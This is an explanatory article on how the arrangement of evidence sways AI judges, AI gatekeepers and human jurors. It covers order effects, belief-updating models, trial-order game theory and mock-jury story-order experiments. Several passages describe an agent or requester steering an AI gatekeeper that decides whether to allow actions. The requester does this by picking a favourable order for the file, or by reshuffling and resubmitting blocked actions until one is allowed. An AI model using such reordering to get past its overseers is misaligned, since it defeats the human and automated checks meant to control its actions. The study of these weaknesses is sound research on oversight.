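# How the arrangement of evidence affects the verdicts of AI judges and human overseers

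## What counts as arrangement, and how its effect is measured

The arrangement of evidence is the order, grouping, position and format in which a decision-maker receives a fixed set of evidence. Psychologists have studied for decades whether arrangement alone can change a jury's verdict. The same question now applies to language models, which researchers and companies use to grade answers, assess legal disputes and decide whether another AI system may take an action.

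In *Attributing Security Outcomes in LLM-Agent Evaluations*, Bounite and Iklassov (2026) had several language models act as gatekeepers for 98 actions that AI agents had proposed during test conversations. For each action, the models received a file containing a policy, the conversation so far and the proposed action, and had to answer allow, block, or ask the user. The researchers then reordered the parts of the file without changing any of the content and asked again. One model, Qwen3.8-27B, received each file in eleven different orders. It gave the same answer both times when an order was repeated, but for 17 of the 98 actions it answered allow under at least one order and block under at least one other.

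The person or system that arranges such a file, its organizer, therefore has some influence on the verdict without changing the contents. How much is harder to say. Even if the verdict depends on the order of the evidence, the organizer can do little to steer it if nobody knows beforehand which order will produce which verdict.

### Who organizes the evidence

An AI judge is a language model that evaluates material by giving a verdict, a score or a preference. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (2023), an early and influential study of AI judges, had models compare the answers of two chatbots. In such studies, the researcher's software sets the order of the answers and has no stake in the result. But with a gatekeeper like the one above, whoever requests the action wants it approved and also assembles the file.

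An overseer is a human or an AI that checks another system's work and whose verdict has consequences for that system. Human overseers increasingly read material that software has prepared and organized. One example is the American Arbitration Association's *AI Arbitrator*, which is used for commercial and construction disputes argued on documents alone. The parties submit their evidence, and the software produces summaries, a case narrative and a timeline, on which the parties can comment. It then analyzes the key issues and drafts an award. A human arbitrator reviews all this, revises the draft and issues the award.

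Scalable oversight methods are meant to let a weaker overseer supervise a more capable AI system. In debate, the best-known of these methods, two AI systems argue for opposing answers and a judge picks the winner. Researchers usually compare it with consultancy, in which a single AI system argues for one answer while the judge asks questions. In *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024) ran both with weaker language models in place of the human judge and assigned the consultant the wrong answer half the time.

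In these methods, the advocate and the designer of the judge's screen each do part of the arranging. In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023) asked human judges questions about a short story that the judges could not read. Each debater had 750 characters a turn, of which up to 250 could be verified quotations from the story, and chose which passages to reveal and when. A consultant had double the allowance and no opponent, so one advocate chose the whole sequence of passages. But a panel on the judge's screen also sorted the quotations back into story order.

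### What arrangement leaves out

Arrangement keeps every item of evidence and leaves its wording unchanged. In Bounite and Iklassov's description of the adversary, the requester may reorder the evidence but may not add, remove or reword any of it. A lawyer who drops an awkward letter from the bundle is selecting evidence, and one who paraphrases the letter is rewording it. Adding a heading such as "The defendant's broken promises" is rhetoric, even though it looks like filing.

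Outside the laboratory, the order, selection and description of evidence tend to vary together. A timeline in an arbitration puts events in order, but somebody also chose and described those events, so if the timeline sways the arbitrator, the order may not be the reason. Experiments can easily mix these too. *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* (2026) compares five ways of delivering one source to an AI judge: the full text, the relevant 11 percent, the text without that 11 percent, numbered sentences that the judge must cite, and a graph of which statements support which, written out as text. The cut-down versions test selection. The graph restates the source in another form. Numbering the sentences comes closest to a pure change of format, but the instruction to cite them is a second change.

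A cleaner design keeps the arguments the same and changes only their order. In *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models*, Suttle and Lillis (2026) had AI judges decide 15 real appeals on which the human judges had split. Other language models wrote each party's arguments. The researchers varied which model wrote them to measure the effect of advocacy. To measure the effect of arrangement, they took the same pairs of arguments, reversed the order of the parties and asked for the verdict again.

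### Four kinds, and some hard cases

That reversal changes the order of the two sides, the kind of arrangement that researchers have tested most on AI judges. Another kind is the order of items within one case, such as the parts of a gatekeeper's file or the findings in a patient's record. A third is grouping. The same testimony can follow the events as they unfolded (story order) or go witness by witness (witness order). Pennington and Hastie (1987), in *Explanation-Based Decision Making*, proposed that decision makers build a causal summary of the evidence. Grouping matters because that summary is easier to build when the testimony is already in story order.

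The last kind covers format and position in a longer text, including the order in which a grading rubric lists the possible scores. *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?* (2026) shuffled a rubric's five score descriptions, so that a judge unaffected by position would pick each place on the list about 20 percent of the time. It found that judges tended to favor particular places, which differed between models.

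Sometimes the order of evidence is itself evidence. Shuffling a file of undated letters, for example, may destroy the only record of which came first. If every letter is dated, shuffling removes no information because a judge can work out the chronology, though a judge that does so badly will still show a real arrangement effect. Placing a rebuttal before the claim it answers also loses information. In the debates run by Michael and colleagues, the two opening statements could be swapped without harm because the debaters wrote them at the same time, but the later speeches could not, because they answered one another.

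Researchers handle this by saying in advance what they will treat as unordered. Bounite and Iklassov shuffle the members of a file but leave alone the turns of a conversation and the sentences of free text. *Can LLMs Value the Right Evidence?* (2026), a study of AI diagnosis, first shuffled findings within each clinical stage, and shuffled across stages only when that gave too few distinct orders. The within-stage shuffles are the safer test, since a doctor may have requested a later examination because of an earlier result. No general rule settles every case, because what counts as arrangement depends on what the judge is supposed to decide. A changed verdict is an effect of arrangement only if the order carried no relevant information.

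### Flip rate, noise floor and direction

A judge is order-invariant if its verdict stays the same when the same evidence is presented in a different order. A judge that revised its beliefs by Bayes' rule, the standard formula for learning from evidence, would be order-invariant whenever the order itself carried no information. The flip rate measures a real judge's departure from order invariance as the share of cases in which the verdict changes when only the arrangement changes.

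Papers use several names for nearly the same quantity. Shi, Ma and colleagues (2024), in *Judging the Judges*, report "position consistency", the share of cases in which the judge picks the same answer in both orders, so a consistency of 80 percent means a flip rate of 20 percent. Bounite and Iklassov call the flip rate "influence". A judge may also prefer an answer in one order and declare a tie in the other, and *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries* (2026) counts such pairs separately from outright reversals. Two studies can therefore correctly report different flip rates for the same judge because they count ties differently.

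A flip rate means little without a noise floor, the share of cases whose verdict changes when the judge receives the identical input again. The floor is often above zero even when the engineer fixes the model version and turns off random sampling. Ayyagari (2026), in *Pinned and Still Unstable*, reran four judges under those conditions and found that they changed between 0.13 and 9.7 percent of their verdicts, probably because of rounding and load-sharing on the servers. The flip rate can still be far above the floor. In *Do MLLM Judges Judge the Edit?* (2026), a judge of edited images reversed 60.9 percent of its verdicts when the images traded places, compared with 10.5 percent when it received the same input again.

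A narrow gap between the flip rate and the noise floor is only weak evidence that order has little effect. Bounite and Iklassov point to a judge that answers yes 50 percent of the time under one order and 60 percent under another. If it runs once in each order, the two verdicts disagree in 0.5 × 0.4 + 0.5 × 0.6 = 50 percent of cases. If it runs twice in the first order, they also disagree in 50 percent. The flip rate equals the noise floor, yet an organizer who always uses the second order raises the share of yes verdicts by ten percentage points. To detect that increase, a researcher has to repeat each order many times and compare how often each one produces a yes.

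Primacy is the greater influence of what comes first, and recency is the greater influence of what comes last. In *Witnesses and Their Testimony*, D. C. Pennington (1982) found primacy in simulated jurors, who convicted most often when the strongest prosecution witnesses came first. Position bias is a judge's tendency to favor an answer or item because of its position. If a judge must choose one of two answers and its choice flips when their order is swapped, it picked the same position both times. Researchers can therefore find the direction of the bias by counting whether more flips favor the first position or the last.

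### One hundred cases in two orders

Suppose an organizer works for claimants. A judge decides 100 disputes twice, once with the claimant's papers first (order A) and once with them last (order B). It finds for the claimant in both orders in 40 cases and against the claimant in both orders in another 40. The other 20 verdicts flip. Here are two judges that fit this description:

| | Even flips | Lopsided flips |
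|---|---|---|
| Claimant wins in both orders | 40 | 40 |
| Claimant loses in both orders | 40 | 40 |
| Claimant wins only in order A | 10 | 18 |
| Claimant wins only in order B | 10 | 2 |
| **Flip rate** | **20%** | **20%** |
| Wins if the organizer always uses A | 50 | 58 |
| Wins if the organizer always uses B | 50 | 42 |
| Wins with the better order for each case | 60 | 60 |

If the claimant wins *a* of the 100 cases only in order A and *b* only in order B, the flip rate is (*a* + *b*)/100 and the difference between the orders is (*a* − *b*)/100. When the flips are even, the difference is zero, and an organizer who always puts the claimant first does no better on average than one who tosses a coin. With the lopsided flips, the claimant wins 16 more cases in order A than in order B, and on average 8 more than if a coin toss decided the order.

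Bounite and Iklassov prove that a total can never move by more than the flip rate, which is the share of verdicts that change, and that it moves by the full amount only if every change goes in the same direction. The overall flip rate does not show how far below this limit a judge falls.

Noise alone is a poor explanation for the lopsided split. Two runs on identical input are interchangeable, so neither tends to favor the claimant, and a flip caused by noise is equally likely to go either way. Under that assumption, a split of 18 to 2 or worse would occur about four times in ten thousand. Noise can easily account for part of an even pattern, however, which is another reason to measure how often verdicts flip between runs on identical input.

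Real judges come close to both columns. In tests by Suttle and Lillis, GPT-5-nano at its lowest reasoning setting reversed 57.8 percent of its results when the parties traded places, but the party listed first won 51.3 percent of the time. This implies that in every hundred cases, about 30 flips favored whichever party was listed first and 28 favored whichever was listed second. Mistral-Small reversed only 35.4 percent of its results, but the party listed first won just 35.3 percent of the time, which implies about 3 flips in favor of the first place and 32 in favor of the second. A lawyer could therefore exploit Mistral-Small by always listing their own side second, even though it reversed fewer results than GPT-5-nano.

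Instability means that verdicts change when the arrangement changes. Steering means that an organizer can choose an arrangement beforehand that makes the wanted verdict more likely. To steer with one fixed order, the organizer needs a judge that favors one position more often than the other, and needs to know which position that is, for instance from earlier cases before the same judge. That knowledge may not apply to other kinds of task, since Shi and colleagues found that a single judge could favor the first answer on one kind of task and the second on another. If results from both kinds are pooled, the changes in verdict may look balanced even though an organizer who knows the kind of task could still pick the favorable order for each.

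### When the organizer can try several orders

All this assumes that the organizer must commit to an order before seeing any verdict. But if a gatekeeper blocks an action, the requester may be able to reorder the file and resubmit it, and anyone with access to the same model can test different orders in private. The organizer can then use whichever order works in each case, which yields 60 wins before either judge, as the last row of the table shows, regardless of the direction of the order effect. With the even judge, a fixed order gained the organizer nothing, but choosing the order case by case wins ten extra cases.

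An organizer who can try more orders is more likely to get the wanted verdict. If a random order has probability *p* of producing that verdict, the chance that at least one of *k* random orders does so is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*. A gatekeeper that would refuse an action under four orders out of five (*p* = 0.2) lets it through in nearly nine cases out of ten when the requester has ten attempts. The experiment by Bounite and Iklassov showed this effect. For six of its seven judges, 71 to 86 percent of the actions that the judge did not allow in the standard order got through in at least one of eight or ten random orders. A flip rate from a single pair of orders will therefore understate how often an organizer who keeps trying can get the wanted verdict.

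Some of that success may have nothing to do with arrangement. A judge with a high noise floor will sometimes reverse its verdict when the requester sends the same file again, so a fair test compares *k* shuffled submissions with *k* submissions of the unchanged file.

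## Formal models of how order affects belief

### The Bayesian standard

Bayes' rule is easiest to apply to a file of evidence in the form of odds. Odds of 4 to 1 on a claim mean that it is four times as likely to be true as false, a probability of 0.80. Each item of evidence has a likelihood ratio: the probability of finding that item if the claim is true, divided by the probability of finding it if the claim is false. The judge multiplies the starting odds by each ratio in turn:

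final odds = starting odds × ratio of item 1 × ratio of item 2 × …

Suppose a claim starts at even odds, and the file holds one item with a likelihood ratio of 4 and another with a likelihood ratio of 1/4. A judge who reads the supporting item first moves the odds from 1 to 4 and back to 1, while one who reads the opposing item first moves them from 1 to 1/4 and back to 1. Both finish at a probability of 0.50 because the order of multiplication doesn't change the product. *Order Effects and Frequency Learning in Belief Updating* (Zhang, Johnson and Wang, 1996) used these numbers in a simulated radar task. Planes on a commercial route were friendly 80 percent of the time, as were planes that identified themselves as commercial. A plane that passed one check and failed the other was friendly half the time, whichever check came first.

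Researchers now test language models against the same standard. *Do Language Models Know What Compelling Scientific Evidence Looks Like?* (2026) compares a model's update after seeing two opposing findings together to the product of its updates after seeing each one alone. *Elicitation Matters* (2026) finds that a language model's final state depends on the order of its observations, unlike that of a Gaussian process, the statistical method it is compared with.

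The multiplication is valid only if each ratio takes account of the items already read. For two items A and B and a claim H, the exact rule is

P(A and B | H) = P(A | H) × P(B | A, H) = P(B | H) × P(A | B, H).

If one of two witnesses only repeats what the other said, whichever the judge hears first might have a likelihood ratio of 4. The second then has a ratio of 1, because the repetition was to be expected whether or not the claim is true. The combined ratio is 4 in both orders, even though each witness's contribution depends on position. A careless judge who multiplies 4 by 4 gets 16 in both orders, which is wrong but is not an order effect. An order effect appears only if the judge treats the pair differently in the two orders, for example by noticing the repetition only when the original comes first. Language models are prone to counting repetition as new evidence. *Provenance-Aware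 Belief Updating in Human-AI Feedback Loops* (2026) cites a finding by Naphade that paraphrases can outweigh distinct support.

Order invariance is therefore a test of consistency, and a judge can pass it while misreading every item. *The Structure of Sequential Updating* (Sarnoff, 2025) examines a family of rules, named after the economist David Grether, in which the judge raises the old odds to some power *a* and multiplies by its own reading of the new item, however distorted. If *a* is 1, order has no effect. If *a* is below 1, the judge partly forgets the earlier evidence at every step, so later items count for more. If *a* is above 1, earlier items count for more, which is called primacy. With *a* = 1/2 and the two items above, reading the supporting item first gives odds of √4 × 1/4 = 1/2, a probability of 0.33, and the reverse order gives a probability of 0.67.

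Order invariance under Bayes' rule also depends on two assumptions that can fail. The judge must give an item the same likelihood ratio wherever it appears, and whoever arranged the items must not have chosen the order for reasons that bear on the claim.

### The belief-adjustment model

The best-known psychological account of order effects is the belief-adjustment model that Hogarth and Einhorn published in 1992. The judge keeps a running belief between 0 and 1 and corrects it after each item:

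new belief = old belief + weight × (strength of item − reference point)

*A pragmatic account of the weak evidence effect* (Barnett, Griffiths and Hawkins, 2022) sets out the "adding" version, which applies when the judge is evaluating a single claim, such as guilt. Strength runs from −1 to +1, and the reference point is 0. The weight is the old belief for a negative item and one minus the old belief for a positive item. A positive item therefore closes a fixed share of the remaining gap to certainty, while a negative item removes a fixed share of the existing belief.

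A judge who starts at 0.5 and reads items of +0.6 and −0.6 ends at a different belief depending on their order. With the positive item first, belief rises to 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.80 and then falls to 0.80 − 0.80 × 0.6 = 0.32. With the negative item first, it falls to 0.20 and then rises to 0.20 + 0.80 × 0.6 = 0.68. After one item, this judge has the same belief as a Bayesian who has read an item with a likelihood ratio of 4 or 1/4. After the second, the Bayesian returns to 0.50, but the judge moves past 0.50 to 0.32 or 0.68.

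The overshoot comes from the weights. Adelman, Bresnick and colleagues write in *Information Order Effects on Expert Judgment* that the larger the anchor, the greater the impact of the same disconfirming information. A nearly certain Bayesian moves much less. At a belief of 0.94, an item with a likelihood ratio of 1/4 lowers the Bayesian's belief to 0.80, whereas an item of −0.6 lowers the adjusting judge's belief to 0.38.

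In the model, the final beliefs produced by the two orders of a positive item of strength *p* and a negative one of strength −*n* differ by exactly *p* × *n*, whatever the starting belief. In the example, the difference is 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.36. Stronger conflict should therefore bring more recency. *Order effects in belief updating with consistent and inconsistent evidence* (1993) found this pattern in its experiments. If all the items are positive, each one multiplies the remaining doubt by a fixed factor, so the order has no effect. *Recency Effects in the Auditor's Belief-Revision Process* (1990) derives the same prediction for auditors, who review evidence one piece at a time.

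With three items, the model implies that a single late item can overturn a file that points the other way. Here are two items of +0.6 and one of −0.6, again from a starting belief of 0.5:

| Order of items | After first | After second | Final belief | Bayesian final belief |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| for, for, against | 0.80 | 0.92 | 0.37 | 0.80 |
| for, against, for | 0.80 | 0.32 | 0.73 | 0.80 |
| against, for, for | 0.20 | 0.68 | 0.87 | 0.80 |

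A judge who finds for the claimant when belief in the claim exceeds 0.5 would reject the claim in the first order and accept it in the other two. An organizer who knew that the judge worked this way could simply put the most helpful item last, without any trial and error. A minority of people make this mistake. Sarnoff found order effects in a quarter to a third of participants, who often ended up favoring the less supported side when the one conflicting signal came last.

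Two variants drop the prediction that order has no effect when all the evidence favors one side. Hogarth and Einhorn's "averaging" version, for running estimates, uses the current belief as the reference point. With a starting belief of 0.5 and a constant weight of 0.5, items rated 0.9 and then 0.7 lead to a final belief of 0.70, while the reverse order leads to 0.75. McKenzie and colleagues (2002) instead raised the reference point to the minimum strength that the judge finds acceptable, which depends on the earlier evidence. If a strong witness has raised that minimum to 0.3, a mildly favorable witness of strength 0.2 counts as −0.1 and lowers belief. The same witness would have raised it if heard first, when the minimum was 0.

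### What the model predicts, and for whom

Hogarth and Einhorn's model predicts different order effects for mixed evidence depending on the task. If the series is short and the items are simple, judging step by step should give recency. Judging once at the end should give primacy, because the judge takes the first items as an anchor and adjusts too little for the rest. If the items are complex, as in a legal case, the model predicts recency with either method. Qiao and Lagnado (2025) explain in *Speak Last and Step-by-Step* that holding many complex items in mind for a single judgment is taxing, so people update as they go instead, and the newest items are the easiest to recall. Long series should shift judgments toward primacy, because people respond less to each further item as they tire.

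These rules are not dependable, though in principle someone arranging evidence could use them to find the best order. Qiao and Lagnado's participants read a complex criminal case and showed recency only when they judged step by step, but the model predicts recency whether or not they judge that way.

These predictions rest partly on human memory and fatigue. A language model usually receives the whole file at once and has all of it available when it answers. Its verdict may still depend on order, but human memory limits cannot explain why, and the effect may not run in the predicted direction.

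A more basic problem is that the model assumes the current belief contains everything the judge needs from the past, so two judges who both stand at 0.7 will react identically to the next item however they got there. Sarnoff calls this property prior sufficiency and distinguishes it from order independence. In her experiment, most participants were unaffected by order, yet prior sufficiency failed for both order-dependent and order-independent participants. Participants usually reported more extreme beliefs after a new signal when they had reached their starting belief through several earlier signals than when they were given the same belief directly. A single running number is therefore too simple a description even of people whose beliefs are unaffected by order.

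### Coherence models

Qiao and Lagnado also asked participants how probable each piece of evidence would be if the defendant were guilty and if not, then applied Bayes' rule to the answers. Participants who judged step by step stayed close to the calculated values throughout, but their final judgments still depended on the order of the two sides. If people combine evidence roughly as the rule requires but reach different judgments, the order has probably changed how strong the evidence seemed to them.

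Coherence models offer a mechanism for order effects. They represent items of evidence and possible verdicts as a network in which some elements support each other and others conflict. Evidence moves the judge toward a verdict, and that leaning in turn changes how the judge sees the evidence. Testimony that fits the favored verdict begins to look more reliable, and other testimony begins to look weaker. This strengthens the leaning, and the process continues until the judge's assessments stop changing. *Ask WhAI* (2025), a study of language models acting as doctors, describes a model that appeared to seek coherence when it had to name a diagnosis and then justify it.

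The same mechanism can produce primacy or recency, depending on when the leaning forms. Suppose a judge halves the force of any item that goes against the current leaning, so that the opposing item's ratio of 1/4 counts as 1/2, or the supporting item's ratio of 4 counts as 2. If the judge reads the supporting item first and immediately leans toward it, the final odds are 4 × 1/2 = 2, a probability of 0.67, which is a primacy effect. Now suppose the judge forms no leaning until both items are read, then leans toward the opposing item because it was read last and is freshest in memory. The judge then discounts the supporting item, and the final odds are 2 × 1/4 = 1/2, a probability of 0.33, which is a recency effect.

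Because the theory allows both results, it is hard to refute by counting verdicts. Its more distinctive prediction is that a judge's rating of a witness should drift toward the emerging verdict, even if that witness testified long before the judge began to lean. In the belief-adjustment model, the judge never re-evaluates earlier items, so a researcher can tell the two theories apart by asking for ratings of the same testimony early and late. The first theory's flexibility makes it hard for an organizer to apply, because the best order depends on when the particular judge starts to make up its mind. The story model of Pennington and Hastie is closely related, but its predictions concern whether testimony follows the order of events, not which side goes first.

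### When order changes what the parties disclose

All these models hold the evidence fixed. In a real trial, each party decides what to present, and the second party decides after hearing the first. D'Agostino and Seidmann (2021), in *The Order of Presentation in Trials*, use game theory to study whether order matters to a judge who reasons perfectly when the parties choose their evidence this way. In their model, a prosecutor and a defendant know the facts and can call the same witnesses. Witnesses cannot lie, but either party may choose not to call some of them, and the judge does not know which witnesses exist. One party presents first, the other presents second, and the judge then convicts or acquits.

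If the available witnesses can always prove guilt or innocence outright, the order makes no difference. The party that the full evidence favors will call everyone, so the judge can treat missing proof as a sign that no proof exists. Order begins to matter when direct proof is sometimes unavailable. One of D'Agostino and Seidmann's examples has four possible situations. The probabilities below are one set that satisfies their conditions, for a judge who convicts if guilt is more likely than not:

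| Situation | Probability | Available witnesses | Defendant |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10% | 1 | innocent |
| B | 35% | 1 and 2 | innocent |
| C | 35% | 2 | innocent |
| G | 20% | 1, 2 and 3 | guilty |

Only witness 3 proves guilt. If the prosecution leads in situation G, it has to call witness 3. If it called only witness 1, the defendant could add witness 2, the evidence would look like situation B, and the judge would acquit. So when only witness 1 appears, the judge knows the situation is A and acquits, and every verdict is correct.

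If the defendant goes first, the same correct outcome is possible, but so is a worse one. In G, the defendant calls only witness 1, and the prosecution adds nothing because it expects a conviction anyway. The judge convicts because a case with only witness 1 could be either A or G, and G is twice as likely. The guilty defendant cannot avoid conviction by also calling witness 2, because the prosecution would then call witness 3. The innocent defendant in A can call only witness 1, so the judge convicts that defendant too.

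D'Agostino and Seidmann compare all the equilibria of the two games and prove that parties with the same witnesses never prefer to lead and sometimes prefer to follow. In the example, the defendant and the judge both want the prosecution to go first, which is the usual order in common law trials. But a longer version of the paper, *The first and last word in debates* (2020), shows that a party may prefer to lead if the two sides have different witnesses. A party that follows will always pick the reply that suits the situation at hand, and because the judge anticipates this, the judge may draw damaging conclusions in other situations. Leading can avoid this problem because it works like a commitment made in advance.

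Order matters in this model only because it changes which witnesses the judge hears. The judge weighs the same set of testimony the same way in any order. As D'Agostino and Seidmann point out, mock-jury experiments with a fixed script cannot detect this effect. Neither can a test that swaps the order of two finished texts shown to an AI judge. The effect can arise wherever the second speaker composes a reply after hearing the first.

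### The choice of order as a signal

In Italian criminal trials the defendant can suggest who goes first. If the defendant chooses after seeing the evidence, the judge can draw conclusions from the choice. In another of D'Agostino and Seidmann's examples, an innocent defendant with a single harmless witness asks to go first, and the judge acquits. The judge then treats asking to go second as a bad sign and convicts everyone who does so, including an innocent defendant who also has a more ambiguous witness. If the defendant always had to go first, every verdict would be correct. More generally, D'Agostino and Seidmann prove that the defendant never prefers having the choice to always going second, and that the judge never prefers to grant the choice.

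A rational judge may want to treat the same two arguments differently depending on who made each one. D'Agostino and Seidmann describe a model of debate by Glazer and Rubinstein (2001) in which the judge commits to rules beforehand. Under the best rules, the verdict may change if the first and second speakers swap their evidence. This is because the second speaker picks a reply to a particular argument, so a weak reply suggests that no better one was available.

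Barnett and colleagues tested that kind of inference on 723 people. Two contestants could see five sticks between one and nine inches long, and each could show the judge one of them. One contestant earned money if the judge decided that the average length was above five inches, the other if it was below. A six-inch stick, taken at face value, supports the first contestant. But participants who expected contestants to show their most extreme stick reasoned that the contestant would have shown a longer one if it existed. Such weak evidence moved them against the side that had shown it, to an average of 34.7 on a scale where 50 is neutral, while the other participants averaged 50.1.

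The parallel is limited because these contestants selected a stick rather than arranging a fixed set. If a judge expects an advocate to open with the best item, a weak opening suggests that nothing better will follow, but a judge who reads the whole file can check. The order then remains informative only if the organizer knows something about the items that the file does not show, for instance that the other side cannot explain a document on the last page. A judge who adjusts for that has a good reason to depart from order invariance.

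## Mock-jury experiments on story order

Evidence at a trial comes in an order that makes it hard to work out what happened. Each witness describes a few episodes, and the next goes back over the same events from another angle. Pennington and Hastie proposed that jurors form a causal summary of the evidence as a story, and that this story, rather than the testimony itself, decides the verdict. If they are right, a lawyer who presents evidence in story order should win more often. Their experiments tested whether regrouping the same statements shifts verdicts in the direction they had predicted.

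### The story model

In the model, a juror decides in three stages. The juror first builds a story from the testimony and general knowledge of how people behave. People expect a story to contain an initiating event, goals, actions and consequences, so the juror fills any gaps with inferences, often about motive.

Jurors next learn what the possible verdicts mean, mostly from the judge's instructions at the end of the trial. Pennington and Hastie's chapter in *Decision Making in Action* (1993) suggests that jurors think of each verdict as a list of required features: who did it, in what state of mind, under what circumstances and by what actions.

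In the last stage, the juror looks for the verdict that best fits the story. In a self-defense case, the juror might have to decide whether "pinned against a wall" amounts to "unable to escape". If the story leaves any required feature of the crime in reasonable doubt, the juror should acquit.

The story also affects how jurors read the law. In *Implications of the Story Model for the Trial Judge's Behavior*, Hastie and Pennington describe jurors struggling with an instruction that a person must "exhaust all means to avoid combat" before claiming self-defense. The jurors often compared the phrase with their own account of the defendant's evening and concluded that he should never have been at the scene. They mistakenly inferred that he had therefore lost his legal right to self-defense.

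A juror may build more than one story. In *The O.J. Simpson Stories*, Hastie and Pennington (1996) explain what makes one story more acceptable than another and apply the model to O. J. Simpson's murder trial. One factor is coverage, the extent to which a story accounts for the evidence. A story in which drug dealers killed the two victims does not by itself explain the blood in Simpson's car, but a story in which the police planted it does.

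Coherence has three components. A story is complete if it has all the expected parts, including a motive. The prosecution supplied one by citing a history of domestic violence. A story is consistent if it contradicts neither itself nor the evidence the juror believes. The defense attacked the consistency of the prosecution's story by bringing out small discrepancies between the forensic investigators' accounts of their work. A story is plausible if it fits what the juror knows about the world, so people who heard the same evidence can differ on how plausible a story is. Hastie and Pennington suggest, in an analysis they call speculative, that experience of police misconduct made the story that police planted evidence more plausible to many Black Americans than to white Americans.

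Uniqueness affects the juror's confidence. If two stories are both coherent, belief in either one should fall.

The order of testimony can affect how easily a juror finds the story that covers the most evidence, or notices that an action followed from a motive. It does not affect which story that is or whether the story contradicts itself. So under the model, order should matter mainly while the juror is building the story.

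### Interviews and a memory test

In *Evidence Evaluation in Complex Decision Making*, Pennington and Hastie (1986) interviewed people from jury pools about their individual verdicts on a criminal case. Participants summarized the evidence as stories, not as lists of arguments for and against. Those who chose different verdicts told different stories, but they understood the verdict categories in much the same way and applied similar criteria, so their disagreement seemed to come from the stories. However, someone who has to explain a verdict to an interviewer may put together a story that played no part in reaching it.

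The first of two experiments published in 1988 avoided this problem by testing memory. It used material from a real murder trial, *Commonwealth v. Johnson*, in which the jury had to decide whether Johnson had murdered a man called Caldwell or killed him in self-defense. According to OnFiction's *juries and stories* (2011), participants read 119 statements, starting with a police sergeant on foot patrol who heard loud voices from the direction of a bar. Some statements belonged to the prosecution's story, some to the defense's, and others to both or neither.

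After giving a verdict, participants took a surprise memory test. Those who had voted guilty recognized more statements from the prosecution's story and were more likely to falsely recognize statements that followed from that story but had never been in the evidence. Those who had voted not guilty showed the same pattern for the defense's story. *What's the story?* (Hastie, 2008) adds that a statement's centrality to the story and its connections to other evidence helped predict how quickly people responded to it and how important they rated it.

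These participants had apparently built stories without being asked to. But they might have picked a verdict first and then built a story to justify it. To test whether stories cause verdicts, Pennington and Hastie had to make one story easier to build without changing the evidence.

### The four-cell experiment

In the second experiment, 130 college students listened to a taped summary of the Johnson case. It had 100 sentences, 50 for each side, followed by a judge's instruction to choose between murder and not guilty. Each side's sentences came either in story order or in witness order, which followed the testimony at the real trial. The prosecution always went first. These are the percentages of students who voted guilty in the four combinations:

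| | Defense in story order | Defense in witness order |
|---|---|---|
| **Prosecution in story order** | 59% | 78% |
| **Prosecution in witness order** | 31% | 63% |

Pennington and Hastie had predicted which combinations would give the highest and lowest conviction rates. On average, story order for the prosecution raised the rate by about 22 percentage points, and story order for the defense lowered it by about 26. In their statistical analysis, these two separate effects were enough to describe the whole table.

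The individual percentages are imprecise because the groups were small. If the groups were equal in size, each had about 32 students, and the 47-point gap between the highest and lowest percentages has a margin of error of about plus or minus 21 points. That gap is far too large to be due to chance, but the 15-point gap between 63 and 78 percent, taken alone, could be.

Each student heard only one arrangement, so the experiment cannot measure a flip rate directly. But the 47-point gap, taken at face value, means that at least 47 percent of such students would vote differently under the two extreme arrangements.

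Story order gave neither side much advantage when both sides had it. The conviction rate was 59 percent, compared with 63 percent when both sides' evidence was in witness order. In a trial where each lawyer arranges only their own evidence, both can choose story order, and the effects largely cancel out. An organizer who prepares the whole file has far more influence because they can give story order to one side only. The conviction rate was 78 percent when only the prosecution had story order and 31 percent when only the defense did. Such a file need not look improper, since a chronology and a set of witness statements are both ordinary ways of presenting a case.

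The students also rated the strength of each side's case and their confidence in the verdict. They rated evidence as stronger when it came in story order, and their rating of one side depended on the order of the other side's evidence too. Confidence was highest among students who heard both sides in story order, whichever verdict they chose. Pennington and Hastie had not predicted this. They took it as further evidence that the strength of the alternative story matters, but it fits poorly with their idea of uniqueness, since two easily built stories should compete and leave jurors less sure. Perhaps people feel more certain when evidence is easy to follow. The greater confidence did not come with greater agreement, since students who heard both sides in story order split 59 to 41, and those who heard neither side in story order split 63 to 37.

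### Memory, credibility and the timing of judgment

In the first of three experiments they published in 1992, Pennington and Hastie tested whether jurors favor the side in story order merely because they remember more of its evidence. Participants in all conditions remembered the evidence equally well, but ease of story construction again changed verdicts. It also changed how much information about a witness's credibility influenced participants. An organizer's choice of order may therefore alter the effect of a challenge to a witness, even if the challenge stays in the file word for word.

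According to Qiao and Lagnado, the 1992 study compared story order with an order based on issues, which disrupted the causal narrative. Because the 1988 comparison was with witness order, the 1992 study makes it less likely that the earlier result depended on some peculiarity of that order. It also suggests that sorting a file by legal issue may affect the verdict, even though it looks neutral.

The other two experiments varied when participants gave their judgments. The story model described a single overall judgment at the end better than Bayesian or linear updating did, while a linear belief-adjustment rule described judgments made after each block of evidence. The completeness of the story had more influence in the conditions that encouraged participants to build a story.

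An organizer therefore needs to know how the judge will give the verdict as well as what is in the file. Requiring a score after every item might weaken the effect of story order but strengthen the effect of the order of the two sides. Qiao and Lagnado found the latter effect only when people judged step by step. This trade-off is a conjecture, because it combines findings from different cases, in experiments more than thirty years apart.

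### Whether regrouping changes only arrangement

All the students in the four-cell experiment heard the same evidence, so its selection cannot explain the differences, but regrouping it may still have changed what they could learn from it. In witness order, one introduction is enough to identify a run of sentences as the police sergeant's, while in story order his sentences are scattered among other people's. Unless the tape keeps identifying the speaker, a listener can lose track and find it harder to discount everything an unreliable witness said.

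Story order also gives jurors information about when events happened. The sentence "Johnson laughed at Caldwell" doesn't include a time, so its position among the other sentences is a clue to when he laughed. Who did what first matters in a self-defense case, so a juror who learns more about the sequence may reasonably reach a different verdict. Some of the effect of story order on verdicts might therefore not count as an effect of arrangement, strictly defined.

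Extra information is unlikely to be the whole explanation, though. Students who heard both sides in story order had the clearest view of the chronology, and 59 percent of them convicted. The rate was 78 percent when only the prosecution's case was in story order and 31 percent when only the defense's was. If the verdicts from the best-organized version of the case are the standard, both one-sided arrangements moved students away from it.

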